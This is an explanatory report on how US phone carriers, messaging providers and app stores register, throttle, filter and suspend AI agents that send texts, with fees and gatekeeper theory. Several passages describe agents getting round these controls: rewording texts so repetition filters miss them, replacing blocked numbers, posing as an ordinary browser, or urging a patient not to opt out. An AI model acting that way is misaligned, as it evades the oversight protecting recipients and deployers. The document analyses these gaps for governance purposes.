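# How phone carriers, messaging platforms and app stores regulate AI agents

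## Why an AI agent needs a gatekeeper's permission

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending messages or operating apps, with little step-by-step human direction. Businesses use agents to answer customers, chase invoices and arrange appointments, and individuals use them to book travel or handle correspondence. Most agents reach people through channels that other companies own. A text message crosses a phone carrier's network, a WhatsApp message passes through Meta's servers, and an app usually arrives on a phone through Apple's or Google's store. These companies decide which automated senders to admit, how much each may send and when to cut one off. They wrote most of their rules to stop spam, fraud and malware, and those rules now also apply to AI agents.

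### What counts as an agent

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement to the 1970s and shows that even the leading AI companies define agents differently. OpenAI's definition focuses on doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model directing its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds the ability to adapt to changing inputs.

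*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the most useful definition for judging channel rules. It defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the program runs. An older automated sender, such as a dental clinic's reminder system, sends a prewritten text at a set time. An agent assigned to fill cancelled appointments may write to a patient, read the reply, offer another slot and then text the next person on the waiting list, without anyone at the clinic having chosen those particular messages in advance.

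### From the model to the recipient

The clinic is the deployer, the business or person that puts an agent into use and on whose behalf the agent acts. The model behind the clinic's agent only produces output. When that output contains an instruction to send a text, a program wrapped around the model carries it out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this program by its common name, the harness. The harness sends the text to a messaging provider, a company that connects a deployer's software to carriers or messaging platforms and passes on their rules. The provider sends the text to the patient's carrier, which delivers it.

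The real path is often longer. The messaging principles of CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, list twelve roles in the system, including connection aggregators, registrars and network security vendors. Several of the companies in these roles apply their own rules. Bird, a messaging provider, says a US sender must comply with the law to be allowed to send a message, with the industry standard for carriers to carry it, and with the provider's rules for the provider to accept it. Bird adds that meeting one of these requirements doesn't mean the sender has met the others. *Beyond TCPA Compliance* (Ricci, 2026), written from a law firm's perspective, similarly warns that companies' lawyers tend to concentrate on the federal telemarketing statute, while in practice a texting programme succeeds or fails depending on whether it gets through registration and vetting in the carriers'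 system.

The path is shorter on a messaging platform. The deployer's software sends messages through the business API, the official interface that lets an organisation's software send and receive them, and one company controls the accounts at both ends.

Some agents can also send texts without a messaging provider by operating a phone or computer directly, tapping and typing as a person would. These texts come from the owner's number, and to the carrier they look like any other personal message.

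### From the developer to the phone

An agent can also reach people as an app. The developer builds the app, usually with the model running on a remote server, and submits it to a store, which reviews and lists it. When a user downloads the app, the phone's operating system prompts them to choose which permissions to grant, such as access to contacts or the microphone.

After an app store reviews an app, it has little further involvement. A carrier handles every text a clinic's agent sends, but an installed app communicates with its model through the developer's servers, not the store's. The developer can change the model or its instructions without submitting a new version, so the app's later behavior may depend on something the store never received.

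| Point on the route | Who can stop the agent there | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | The model's developer | Train the model to refuse; close the customer's account |
| Harness | The deployer or app developer | Require approval before actions; switch the agent off |
| Messaging provider | The provider | Reject messages; drop the deployer as a customer |
| Carrier or messaging platform | The carrier or platform | Refuse registration; slow or block messages; suspend the number or account |
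| App store | The store's operator | Reject the app; remove it; close the developer's account |
| Phone | The recipient or user | Block the sender; refuse permissions; delete the app |

The controls nearest the agent are uneven. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents from public documents and correspondence with their developers. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them, but none for four that act autonomously. Those four may have undocumented stop controls, but these would be little help to a deployer who cannot find them.

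### Three gatekeepers and their tools

Here, a gatekeeper is a carrier, messaging platform or app store whose permission an agent needs to reach users. Messaging providers and model developers can also stop an agent, but a deployer can often replace them. Nine of the thirty products in the index let the customer choose between models from different suppliers. A clinic that has a dispute with its messaging provider can look for another, but it cannot choose a different carrier for its patient.

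Gatekeepers have three main tools: registration, throttling and removal. Registration requires a sender or developer to state who it is, and often what it intends to do, before it gets access. US carriers require it for business texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers, under a system called 10DLC. Throttling limits how many messages a sender may send in a given period. App stores have almost no equivalent, because an app's traffic does not pass through them. Removal includes blocking messages, suspending a number or account, and delisting an app, which stops new users from getting it from the store. But copies already on phones generally keep working as long as the developer keeps the servers running.

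These rules apply whether or not the sender is an AI agent. Kelley Drye, in *CTIA Publishes New Messaging Principles and Best Practices Guidance*, summarises the aim of the 2017 edition of the carriers' principles as getting wanted messages through and keeping unwanted ones to a minimum. A message can be unwanted whether a clerk, a script or a language model wrote it. The rules are tied to numbers, accounts and developers, and an agent has to use one of these, so the existing rules already cover it. Carriers therefore don't have to argue about what counts as an AI agent. But the rules are based on what made spam a nuisance, chiefly volume and lack of consent, and an agent can do harm while sending few messages to people who agreed to receive them.

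The open web has no such gatekeeper. A website can publish a robots.txt file listing which automated visitors it will accept, but Staufer and colleagues report that agents acting for a user often ignore it. Six of the thirty agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only seven publish stable identifiers that a site could use to recognise them. Twenty-one have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. A website may also have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to agree terms with them. A carrier that requires registration, or an app store that requires a developer account, at least has a name and a contract before any message or app goes out.

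### When control through a third party works

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold one party liable for failing to prevent the misconduct of another. His subject was "gatekeeper liability", which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by declining to approve fraudulent accounts. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

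- There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
- Gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties. A clinic whose genuine messages end up in a spam filter is one of these.

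The conditions are a test for creating a legal duty, but they are also a good guide to where a gatekeeper's own policies will work. Such policies make up much of what carriers, platforms and stores demand of agents. The case for a gatekeeper is strong when a deployer is anonymous, is abroad or has no money, because penalties are then a poor deterrent. Spam drives a carrier's customers to complain, so the carrier has its own reason to fight it, but it has much less reason to look for an agent that misleads people one at a time in polite, well-written messages. A gatekeeper's reliability depends on whether deployers have other ways to reach people, and one whom the carriers block can try a messaging platform, email or a website. Counting messages costs a gatekeeper little, but working out whether a conversation is honest is expensive.

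Among the roles Kraakman also distinguished for gatekeepers are the bouncer and the chaperone. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away parties who look bad on some simple measure, while a chaperone knows its client well and watches its conduct over time. Registration checks and volume limits do a bouncer's job. Agents seem to need a chaperone because, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* explains, how a step should be judged depends on the steps before it. A text asking a patient to confirm her date of birth is harmless if the clinic's agent has just booked her in, but alarming if the agent sending it has just downloaded a stolen list of phone numbers, and the carrier handles the same text in both cases. On Kraakman's account, channel rules would therefore probably restrain crude, high-volume misuse fairly well and subtle misuse poorly.

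Zittrain also expected the fight to move from the network to control over software and the devices that run it, because peer-to-peer software was removing the intermediaries that regulators had relied on. He wrote this two years before Apple opened its App Store. Agents that run on a user's own machine and account also push the fight toward software and devices, since they leave the network operator with less to act on.

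### Private firms as public enforcers

Kraakman's typical gatekeeper was a professional whom the supervised firm had hired and could replace, so an auditor who refused to sign might lose a client. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes a newer arrangement, in which public agencies require very large companies to police the businesses that depend on them. These companies write a right to inspect into their contracts and punish violations mainly by ceasing to do business with the offender. That gives them power over the businesses they supervise, since a developer that Facebook cuts off may lose its market.

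Van Loo's technology cases come from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. In 2016 a court held Amazon accountable for charges, sometimes thousands of dollars, that children had run up inside other companies' apps in its store. After a 2012 FTC order, Facebook reported an apparently extensive programme of questionnaires and security audits for outside companies. The programme did not prevent Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, from obtaining the data of millions of users.

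The argument for relying on such firms is that they have more staff and better information than a regulator. Facebook had recently hired thousands of reviewers when the whole FTC employed 1,100 people. If this also holds for AI agents, a carrier or app store will usually notice a misbehaving sender before a regulator does, and can act on it the same day.

Van Loo's reservations apply to AI agents at least as well. Losing one channel hurts less when others are open. When several companies share oversight, as the provider, aggregator and carrier that handle a text message do, each may assume that another is paying attention. Enforcement can also be for show. In one FTC case, a company representative reassured a telemarketer that the written reprimands existed "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". Banks that had to supervise vendors of AI services, including chatbots, found it extremely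 difficult. A gatekeeper may also compete with the businesses it inspects, which gives those businesses a reason to withhold information and the gatekeeper a reason to be strict. This conflict has since arisen over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp.

It is not known whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks. Van Loo cites a study in which more frequent government inspections cut factory pollution by about three percent, and says that the largest firms remain untested as regulators of others. His cases also involve duties that a government agency imposed and could check. When a gatekeeper polices AI agents purely under its own policy, there may be no public body checking whether it does so.

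### Four questions for any channel

The two accounts suggest what to find out about a channel before relying on its rules to restrain a particular agent.

1. Whom does the gatekeeper identify? It may know the deployer, the messaging provider, the app's developer or just a phone number. The name on file may not belong to whoever can correct the fault. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent made with a business agent-builder as a joint product of the platform and its customer, neither of whom fully controls or sees what the other contributed.

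2. What can the gatekeeper observe? Message counts and complaints are the easy part. Content is harder, and the chain of actions that led to a message usually stays inside the deployer's systems.

3. What can the gatekeeper do? The answer includes how quickly it can act, whether its action reaches copies of the agent already in use, and whether the deployer has another way to the same people.

4. Who can challenge the decision? Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that the tradition Kraakman founded treats the people at the gate as sources of misconduct and pays little attention to their rights. A clinic that a carrier has blocked by mistake needs some way to be heard, and so does a patient whose complaint about an agent went nowhere. Neither should count on a court, because judges have rarely held private companies to the standards that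 bind public authorities, even when the companies do public work.

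## Registering an agent to send text messages in the United States

A US clinic has to complete 10DLC ("10-digit long code") registration before its agent can text patients. The Campaign Registry holds the records. Ricci recounts that the major carriers created this database in 2020 in response to spam and fraud. The Campaign Registry (2026) requires registration from any business that texts customers or employees from a ten-digit number, even one that sends only individual messages. According to AgentMessage, a messaging provider for AI agents, all US carriers have blocked unregistered business texts since February 2025.

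The clinic can't file the registration itself, so its messaging provider does. The registry records messaging purposes but doesn't review, approve or reject them. The provider and the intermediaries between it and the carriers do that. So the first company to judge the clinic's application is one the clinic pays, although a provider that lets spam through presumably risks its standing with the carriers.

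### The brand

The clinic first registers a brand, which the registry defines as the company that the recipient believes is sending the message. The brand here is therefore the clinic, not the firm that built its agent. *A2P 10DLC Campaign Onboarding Guide*, from the large messaging provider Twilio, covers a nearly identical case, in which a company that makes software for dentists must register each dental practice instead of itself. If one vendor's agent has the same fault at 200 clinics, the carriers see 200 separate brands. Vonage's *10DLC* guide lists a reseller ID among the required details, which could connect those brands if the vendor also resells the messaging service.

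The clinic supplies its legal name, tax number, address and website. Sinch says the basic identity check compares the tax number with the legal name. According to CallSphere's guide for AI voice agents, the tax number must be at least 15 days old. Someone without a tax number can register as a sole proprietor, confirm the registration with a one-time password and run a single campaign.

A matching name and number show that the company exists, but they are weaker evidence that the person filling in the form works there. The registry addresses this problem only for publicly traded companies. Under The Campaign Registry's *Authentication+ 2.0* (2025), an outside firm checks that a contact's email address belongs to the company's web domain, then emails that person a PIN that expires after seven days. Free email accounts and shared addresses, such as a sales inbox, don't qualify. A privately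 held clinic doesn't go through this check, so it would probably be easier to impersonate than a publicly traded company.

Most brands also need a vetting score from 0 to 100, which affects how much they may send. An outside firm assigns the score after examining the company, not its software. Vonage requires this vetting for every kind of campaign except a low-volume mixed one. Vonage's list of changes that typically require a business to verify itself again includes its entity type, legal name, tax number and the country that issued that number, but not the model behind its agent.

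### The campaign

The second thing to register is the campaign, the stated purpose of the messages. Twilio's guide takes an applicant through these fields:

1. **Use case.** The applicant picks a category such as customer care, account notification, marketing or mixed. The category "agents and franchises" has nothing to do with AI agents: it is for businesses with many local offices or representatives.
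2. **Description.** This must state who is sending, who is receiving and why.
3. **Proof of consent.** The applicant describes how people sign up and links to a page or screenshot showing what they see. A web form needs a consent box that the patient ticks herself, a description of the messages and their frequency, a notice about charges, and instructions for getting help and for stopping. If patients agree by phone, the applicant submits the script.
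4. **Privacy policy and terms.** The policy must state that the business won't share phone numbers and consent records with others for marketing. Twilio's *A2P 10DLC campaign registration will require privacy policy and terms & conditions* (2026) made links to both documents compulsory for new campaigns registered through its software interface from 30 June 2026. Campaigns already on file are exempt.
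5. **Sample messages.** Twilio requires two to five. The applicant also declares whether messages will contain links, phone numbers, loan offers or age-restricted content.
6. **Automatic replies.** The applicant supplies the texts that people will get when they write HELP or STOP.

Neither this guide nor the *10DLC campaign registration form* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a field for whether an AI model will write the messages. A carrier that looks up the clinic's campaign learns that it sends appointment messages to patients who agreed to them, but not that an agent decides whom to text next.

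### Fees, review and rejection

Cardoso (2025), in *TCR Fees and Pricing*, gives the registry's own charges, last updated in January 2026. The list leaves out a $15 charge for reviewing a campaign, which appears in Twilio's *What pricing and fees are associated with the A2P 10DLC service?*

| Item | Fee |
| --- | --- |
| Brand registration | $4.50, once |
| Standard vetting, with score | $41.50, once |
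| Campaign review, through Twilio | $15 per campaign |
| Most standard campaigns | $10 a month |
| Low-volume mixed campaign | $1.50 a month |
| Appeal against an identity check or standard vetting result | $11 |

At these prices, a clinic with one standard campaign pays $181 in its first year, before any charges per message, while the low-volume route costs $37.50. Providers disagree about the limit for low-volume use. Twilio sets it at 6,000 messages a day, while Telnyx's *Campaign Use Case Examples & Sample Messages* sets it at 6,000 a month. Neither price will deter a fraudster, but having to provide a real company's name and tax number might.

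Published review times vary widely. The Campaign Registry gives one to four weeks. AWS's form page gives at least four to six weeks, but its *10DLC registration process* describes approval as instant in most cases and taking up to four weeks in others. That document also attributes the approval to the registry, which says it doesn't approve anything. Deutsche Telekom's *10 DLC Campaigns Overview* allows up to seven days for all the US carriers to agree. A clinic should probably plan for a month or more.

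Most rejections concern paperwork. Proof of consent is the most common problem at Twilio and a frequent one at GoTo. The reasons listed in AWS's *Understanding rejection reasons* include a website that reviewers cannot open, a vetting score that is too low, and a description that doesn't match the sample messages. Twilio's reviewers also flag a brand whose name, website and email domain seem to belong to different businesses, which gives private companies some protection against impersonation that the tax-number check doesn't provide. A few grounds for rejection concern the sender's conduct. Twilio's example of an unacceptable sample message is a text asking a stranger whether he owns a certain house that the sender wants to buy.

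After approval, the clinic links one or more phone numbers to the campaign, which AgentMessage says takes minutes. When the agent then sends a text, the carrier can look up the number and find the clinic and its stated purpose.

### Three levels of consent

The standard behind these forms is CTIA's *Messaging Principles and Best Practices*. The May 2023 edition replaced one from 2019, and Ricci still treated it as current in May 2026. Bird warns that the 2019 text remains online and that many links lead to it.

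CTIA distinguishes three kinds of message by the consent each needs:

- **Conversational.** The person texts first and the business only responds with relevant information. Her message counts as implied consent, and the business needs no further permission.
- **Informational.** The person gives her number and agrees to texts for a specific purpose, such as appointment reminders. This is express consent, and she can give it aloud, by text or on a form.
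- **Promotional.** The message promotes a product or service, or prompts the person to buy something, go somewhere or take some other action. The business needs express written consent, for which a ticked box online is enough.

The level of consent an agent needs can change within a single conversation, while a system that sends only prewritten reminders always needs the same level. If a patient texts the clinic to ask when it opens, the agent can answer under implied consent. If it then adds her to a list for weekly reminders, it needs express consent, and Twilio's messaging policy (2026) states that an incoming question doesn't permit recurring messages. If it mentions a discount on teeth whitening, it probably needs written consent, since CTIA warns that adding a detail such as a coupon code can turn an informational text into a promotional one. A text offering a cancelled appointment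 is harder to classify. It prompts the patient to go somewhere, but a patient who joined the waiting list asked for this message, so it seems better to treat it as informational.

Under CTIA's principles, a sender should let people opt out at any time by text, phone or email, and should act on ordinary phrases such as "please opt me out" as well as the standard STOP. The sender may then send only one confirmation. A language model is likely to be better than a keyword list at understanding a patient who writes that she has had enough of these texts, but it might reply by asking her to reconsider, which would break the rule.

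Twilio and Vonage can both handle opt-out keywords themselves, so a patient's STOP need not depend on the agent's judgement. This is one of the few controls in the system that would work on a misbehaving agent mid-conversation. However, "cancel" is a common opt-out keyword, so a patient who texts it to cancel an appointment could opt out of the clinic's messages by accident. CTIA makes an exception for words that could cause an unintended opt-out, and Vonage advises senders to choose their keywords with this risk in mind.

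### Why a voluntary code binds

CTIA describes its principles as voluntary and says they impose no contractual or technical requirements. They acquire force when companies adopt them in their own policies and contracts, which CTIA says companies may do, with changes. Ricci reports that after the 2023 update the carriers made compliance mandatory for business messaging. Twilio's policy requires customers to give recipients the information CTIA's standards call for. T-Mobile's *Enterprise Messaging Services Addendum* (2026) has the customer warrant that all its traffic is correctly classified and authorised under T-Mobile's messaging policies, including the registration requirements. According to Bird, senders who ignore the principles have their messages filtered rather than being fined. Filtering can be the more immediate threat when messages are time-sensitive, such as a clinic's reminders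 that must arrive by Monday.

Under the code, CTIA also expects senders to get consent even when the law doesn't require it. The main federal statute on automated calls and texts is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), and much of its consent requirement for texts depends on whether the sender used an "automatic telephone dialing system". In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited that term to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. An agent that texts patients from a waiting list probably falls outside the definition, though separate do-not-call rules still restrict marketing.

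Ricci gives two further differences. The TCPA allows some transactional and informational texts without prior express consent, while CTIA's guidelines call for documented consent in almost every commercial programme. The TCPA also doesn't require a business to publish a privacy policy or terms of service, but reviewers treat both as central. For CTIA, documenting consent means recording the time and medium of consent, the language the person saw, the campaign it covers, the person's phone number and identity, and the IP address if there is one. These records would help anyone investigating an agent that had texted people who never agreed, but the sender holds them and may be the party under investigation.

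The federal "one-to-one consent" rule is not in force, although guides from messaging vendors often describe it as if it were. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the rule in 2023 to stop comparison websites from collecting one consent on behalf of dozens of sellers. It would have required separate consent for each seller's automated marketing calls and texts. The Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck it down in January 2025, in *Insurance Marketing Coalition v. FCC*, days before it was due to take effect. The court held that the FCC had gone beyond the statute, which requires only "prior express consent".

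The ruling has a limited effect on registered senders, because the industry code contains nearly the same rule. CTIA says that an opt-in should apply only to the sender and campaign for which the person gave it, and that senders should not use rented, bought or shared lists. Twilio also requires each recipient's consent to each sender for each subject. An insurance broker whose agent texts people from a purchased list of leads might therefore have a defence in court but still lose access to the network.

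### Business or consumer

These requirements apply to messages sent by or for an organisation, which CTIA calls non-consumer messages. Texts that individuals send on their own behalf are consumer messages and need no registration. CTIA's Exhibit I lists the attributes of typical consumer traffic, and an AI agent can match them closely. For example, the clinic's agent could resemble a consumer in volume, speed and balance of sent and received messages if it sent 900 texts a day at 20 a minute and patients sent about one reply to each.

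| Attribute | Typical consumer, per CTIA | The clinic's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 15 to 60 messages a minute | 20 a minute |
| Volume | 1,000 a day | 900 a day |
| Sending numbers | One | One |
| Recipients | 100 per message | One per message |
| Balance | About one sent for each received | About one for one |
| Repetition | 25 repetitive messages | Depends on how the agent writes |

The agent sends its 900 messages for the day in 45 minutes. CTIA notes that consumers rarely send more than a few hundred messages a day, so 900 is unusual but within the stated figure. An older system sending 900 copies of one reminder would fail the repetition test in the last row, but an agent that uses a language model to word each text differently might pass it.

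The clinic must register even if its texts meet the thresholds for speed, volume and balance. CTIA says that these attributes illustrate consumer messaging but do not define it. A footnote to the exhibit classes organisations' conversational texts as non-consumer because of who sends them, even when they meet the thresholds.

Suppose a bride has her personal assistant agent send the same traffic from her own number, texting each of 150 wedding guests six times about travel, meals and hotel rooms. She is an individual acting for herself, and Section 4.1.2 of the principles treats consumers' use of automation to help compose and send messages as typical consumer operation. On the most natural reading, she doesn't need to register, even though her agent may behave exactly as the clinic's does.

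That reading is uncertain. CTIA's example of acceptable automation is a phone that answers a missed call with "Driving now, can't talk", a fixed reply to someone who made contact first. The bride's agent starts conversations, chooses the words and decides when to follow up. CTIA elsewhere describes consumer messages as "uniquely originated" or chosen at the consumer's direction, but does not say how specific the direction must be, so "Sort out the hotel rooms" may or may not be enough. If a guest also uses an agent, messages between the two agents would fit the literal wording of "machine-to-machine communications", which CTIA lists as an example of non-consumer traffic, though it apparently had devices and business systems in mind.

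Twilio avoids these questions by classifying messages by their route. It treats everything sent through its service as non-consumer, including messages from chatbots and virtual assistants, and reserves the person-to-person label for conversations between two humans. According to Twilio's *A2P 10DLC Brand Registration*, US carriers also treat any message from a platform like Twilio as non-consumer. So the bride has to register, presumably as a sole proprietor, if her assistant sends messages through Twilio, but probably not if it operates her phone.

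### Sample messages and generated text

To provide sample messages, a sender has to know roughly what it will send. AWS wants samples that reflect the real messages "as accurately as possible", and Vonage wants them to represent what the sender will send. This is easy with a template, but the message an agent will send a patient next Thursday doesn't exist yet and will depend partly on what she writes on Wednesday.

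Providers differ even on ordinary templates. Twilio recommends brackets for the parts that change, such as a name or date, while AWS forbids placeholder text. AgentMessage's *Sample messages* recommends a filled-in example, with a note on which parts vary if the sender needs to show that. AgentMessage's customers build agents, but the advice includes no separate procedure for text that a model composes, in which the entire message could vary.

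Sources also disagree about what the samples commit a sender to. AgentMessage says that carriers later compare them with live traffic, and Deutsche Telekom, the parent company of T-Mobile in the US, says that carriers use them to check whether a sender is keeping to its use case. But GetThru's *Use Case Sample Messages* says that the samples are not used for enforcement and that the requirements apply only to the samples themselves. These accounts are easier to reconcile if approval covers a campaign's purpose rather than its exact wording. Sent's *10DLC Registration Guide* comes closest to saying this. It allows senders to update their samples later but not to send messages outside their registered use cases. On that view, a clinic's agent may word a reminder in any way, but may not sell products under a campaign registered for account notifications.

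A deployer can build part of this into the agent's harness, which can reject any draft that omits the clinic's name, or that contains a link when the campaign declared none. A carrier could also check for links, because the declaration is on file and links are easy to detect. Neither could as easily catch an agent that stays on topic but gets the facts wrong, such as by telling a patient that she doesn't need to fast before a blood test when she does. That text names the clinic, is about her appointment and contains no link, so it would look similar to the approved samples.

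The language rules also make the samples a loose check. According to AgentMessage, reviewers read only English and reject samples in any other language, but an approved sender may use other languages. A clinic with mostly Spanish-speaking patients can therefore get its campaign approved without a reviewer seeing any messages in Spanish.

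## Sending limits, filtering and suspension on phone networks

Once a campaign is approved, the clinic's vetting score largely determines how fast its agent may text. AT&T limits how many texts a campaign can send per minute, while T-Mobile limits how many a brand can send per day.

### From a vetting score to a limit

Telnyx's *10DLC Rate Limits & Throughput* lists the limits for standard campaigns. The table also shows how long an agent would take to send 50,000 one-part texts to each carrier's users.

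| Vetting score | AT&T limit per minute | Time for 50,000 | T-Mobile limit per day | Time for 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75–100 | 4,500 | 11 minutes | 200,000 | 1 day |
| 50–74 | 2,400 | 21 minutes | 40,000 | 2 days |
| 25–49 | 240 | 3.5 hours | 10,000 | 5 days |
| 1–24 | 240 | 3.5 hours | 2,000 | 25 days |
| Sole proprietor, no score | 15 | 56 hours | 1,000 | 50 days |

T-Mobile limits a company that skips vetting to 2,000 texts a day, unless the company belongs to the Russell 3000, an index of large US companies. AT&T sets fixed limits for some kinds of campaign, including 4,500 texts a minute for political campaigns, whatever their vetting score. Verizon has published no figures and, according to Telnyx, relies on content filtering. Vonage's *Throughput Limits for A2P 10 DLC Numbers* applies AT&T's limits to Verizon to keep things simple for customers.

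AT&T's limit does little against a determined sender, since even the worst score allows 50,000 texts in an afternoon. T-Mobile's limit is much stricter for senders with low scores. Vonage says that texts over AT&T's limit generally wait in a queue, while texts over T-Mobile's fail and the sender has to wait for the count to reset at midnight Pacific time. If the agent's harness automatically retries failed texts, a runaway agent could start sending again every night.

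Twilio used to warn customers when they had used 50% and 70% of T-Mobile's daily allowance. Twilio's *T-Mobile A2P 10DLC Daily Limit Warning Error Codes 30025, 30026, and 30027* (2026) announced that these warnings would stop from 21 May 2026. Twilio still reports an error at 100%, so a deployer who wants to notice a runaway agent before then has to monitor the message count.

Long texts use up the allowance faster. Twilio's *30026*, a help page on one of the retired warnings, describes a cap that counts each part when the network splits a long text. If an agent's replies run to three parts each, sending 50,000 of them would take four days instead of two at a score of 50 to 74. A language model that writes long explanations could therefore exhaust a limit that was ample for the clinic's old templates.

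Telnyx advises companies that want a good score to have a working website, a tax number that matches their legal name, a phone number that people can find through Google and an email address at their own domain. The score is therefore mainly evidence that someone could find the company after something went wrong. Because higher scores bring higher daily caps, the best-established companies can also do the most damage in a day. A faulty agent at a top-scoring brand could send 200,000 texts to T-Mobile users before reaching the cap, a hundred times as many as one at an unvetted brand.

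T-Mobile's cap applies to everything sent under one tax number, even if the business splits its traffic between several providers. This stops a single deployer from getting around the cap by adding providers, but it doesn't limit the total sent by a vendor whose agent works for many deployers. If 200 clinics use the same agent and each has the lowest score, together they can send 400,000 texts a day to T-Mobile users. The clinic from the earlier example sends 900 texts a day, which is below every daily cap in the table, so these limits wouldn't stop its agent from giving patients bad advice.

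### What the filters look at

Carriers don't publish their filter settings, but their codes of conduct show what the carriers filter for. AT&T (2021) attaches a blocking policy to each class of campaign, covering speed, traffic patterns and content. AT&T can override the policy manually or by algorithm, depending on the reputation of the campaign or provider, and doesn't have to tell the sender. T-Mobile's *Code of Conduct* (2020) is more specific about complaints and opt-outs. Both editions are several years old, so the details may have changed.

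Many of the codes' rules prohibit making one sender look like many. "Snowshoeing" means spreading similar texts across many phone numbers so that no single number attracts attention. AT&T and T-Mobile both ban it, along with automatically replacing blocked numbers. They also object to senders who rotate web addresses between otherwise similar texts. AT&T bans public link shorteners in bulk texts, as well as links to websites whose owner isn't clear. T-Mobile tells senders to avoid odd spellings, which spammers use to get past word filters.

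A language model makes some of these signals less useful because it can word every text differently and in good English. Links are still a useful signal for scams that need them, but a scam that develops through conversation may not include one until the victim trusts the sender, or at all.

Recipients can also report an unwanted text by forwarding it to 7726 (SPAM on a keypad) or using the "Report Junk" option in Apple's and Google's messaging apps. In *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts*, Leggin (2025) testified to Congress for CTIA that carriers use these reports to update their filters in real time. If a report contains a suspicious link, the carrier's staff investigate the website and can pass the address to Google, so that most browsers block it.

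In its 2020 code, T-Mobile tells the companies that connect senders to its network to monitor a campaign, or audit its consent records, if more than 0.5% of recipients opt out. It suggests immediate suspension if more than 4% opt out within 24 hours. For 50,000 recipients, those thresholds are 250 and 2,000 people, but a clinic that texts 300 patients in a day would pass the first with two opt-outs and the second with 13. Because "cancel" counts as an opt-out, two patients cancelling appointments could trigger an audit even if the agent did nothing wrong.

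The opposite error seems more worrying, because complaints and opt-outs only work when recipients realise that something is wrong. If a clinic wrongly tells a patient by text that she needn't fast before a blood test, she has no reason to report the message as spam.

AT&T's code also applies to the bride whose assistant texts wedding guests from her own number. CTIA's principles probably treat those texts as consumer messages, but AT&T classes a text as automated if software generates any of its content. AT&T exempts a personal message sent to a whole small social group, but that exemption wouldn't cover an agent writing to guests one at a time. Under AT&T's definition, the bride's agent is an unregistered automated sender and may not exceed the rate for ordinary personal texting. However, AT&T probably couldn't tell who had composed the texts, and they would get through if sent at a normal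 pace.

### From a blocked text to a suspended provider

Sinch, which connects other messaging companies to the carriers, describes a process based on CTIA's severity levels. Together with the carriers' codes, it suggests roughly this sequence:

1. **Blocked texts.** Sinch checks traffic in near real time and blocks some texts before they reach a carrier.
2. **Alert.** If opt-outs or 7726 reports rise, the provider warns the customer, who must deal with the cause.
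3. **Consent audit.** The carrier or provider asks for proof that recipients agreed to the texts.
4. **Suspension.** The carrier or provider stops the campaign or number while it investigates.
5. **Termination.** After repeated or unresolved incidents, the sender loses its numbers or its access altogether.

T-Mobile's code calls for immediate suspension in serious cases, classed as "Severity 0", such as phishing, fraud and hijacked accounts. The provider then has 24 to 48 hours to correct the problem and send an analysis of its root cause. Sinch expects this analysis to include a timeline and measures to prevent a repeat. The carrier may have to approve reinstatement, and some campaigns are never reinstated.

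A root-cause analysis is easier to write when the message came from a template than when an agent wrote it. A clinic that sent out a bad link can show that it has replaced the link. If its agent invented a discount and texted it to 300 patients, the clinic may never find out exactly why, and a promise to improve the model's instructions isn't strong evidence that it won't happen again. A rule in the harness that blocks any text mentioning a price would be more convincing.

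AT&T can also suspend the messaging provider without notice. T-Mobile holds the companies connected directly to its network solely responsible for the conduct of the senders whose messages they carry. These rules give providers a good reason to act against misconduct before a carrier does. But if a carrier suspended a provider, the provider's innocent customers would lose service too.

Suspending a number or campaign does not stop the software from running elsewhere. If one clinic loses its campaign because of a fault in the vendor's agent, the same agent can keep texting for the other 199 clinics until someone notices the connection. An agent with permission to order phone numbers might also try to finish its task by replacing a blocked number with a new one, which carriers prohibit. Deployers should probably withhold that permission.

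### Who pays the fines

Bird describes filtering as the penalty for ignoring CTIA's principles, but T-Mobile also charges for breaches of its own rules. Lizama, in *10 DLC Non-Compliance Fines*, sets out the charges for Vonage's customers:

| Violation | T-Mobile's charge |
| --- | --- |
| Phishing or other social engineering | $2,000 |
| Illegal content | $1,000 |
| Other violations, including prohibited content such as tobacco promotion | $500 |
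| Third and each later content-violation notice to the same sender | $10,000 |
| Evasion, such as snowshoeing or replacing a blocked number | $1,000 |
| Campaign with no phone number linked to it | $250 a month |

Deutsche Telekom lists the same $10,000 and $1,000 charges. It also lists another $10,000 charge for texting from an unregistered number if a recipient complains to T-Mobile. The sanctions in AT&T's code are instead a lower message class, suspension or termination.

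"Evasion" includes sending content that differs from what the sender registered for the campaign. An honest deployer whose agent goes off topic is more likely to break this rule than any other. If the clinic registered appointment reminders and the agent recommends teeth whitening, T-Mobile could treat the texts as evasion even though the clinic didn't intend it.

The charges pass through the same companies as the texts. T-Mobile bills the company connected to its network, which bills its customer, and so on down to the deployer. Intermediaries may add their own fees. From 1 September 2026, Sinch charges up to $1,000 for each Severity 0 incident, on top of the carrier's fine, and $7,500 a month for managing a customer on a formal improvement plan. Lizama lists similar fees from Vonage's messaging partners, including $250 for an alert about a possible problem.

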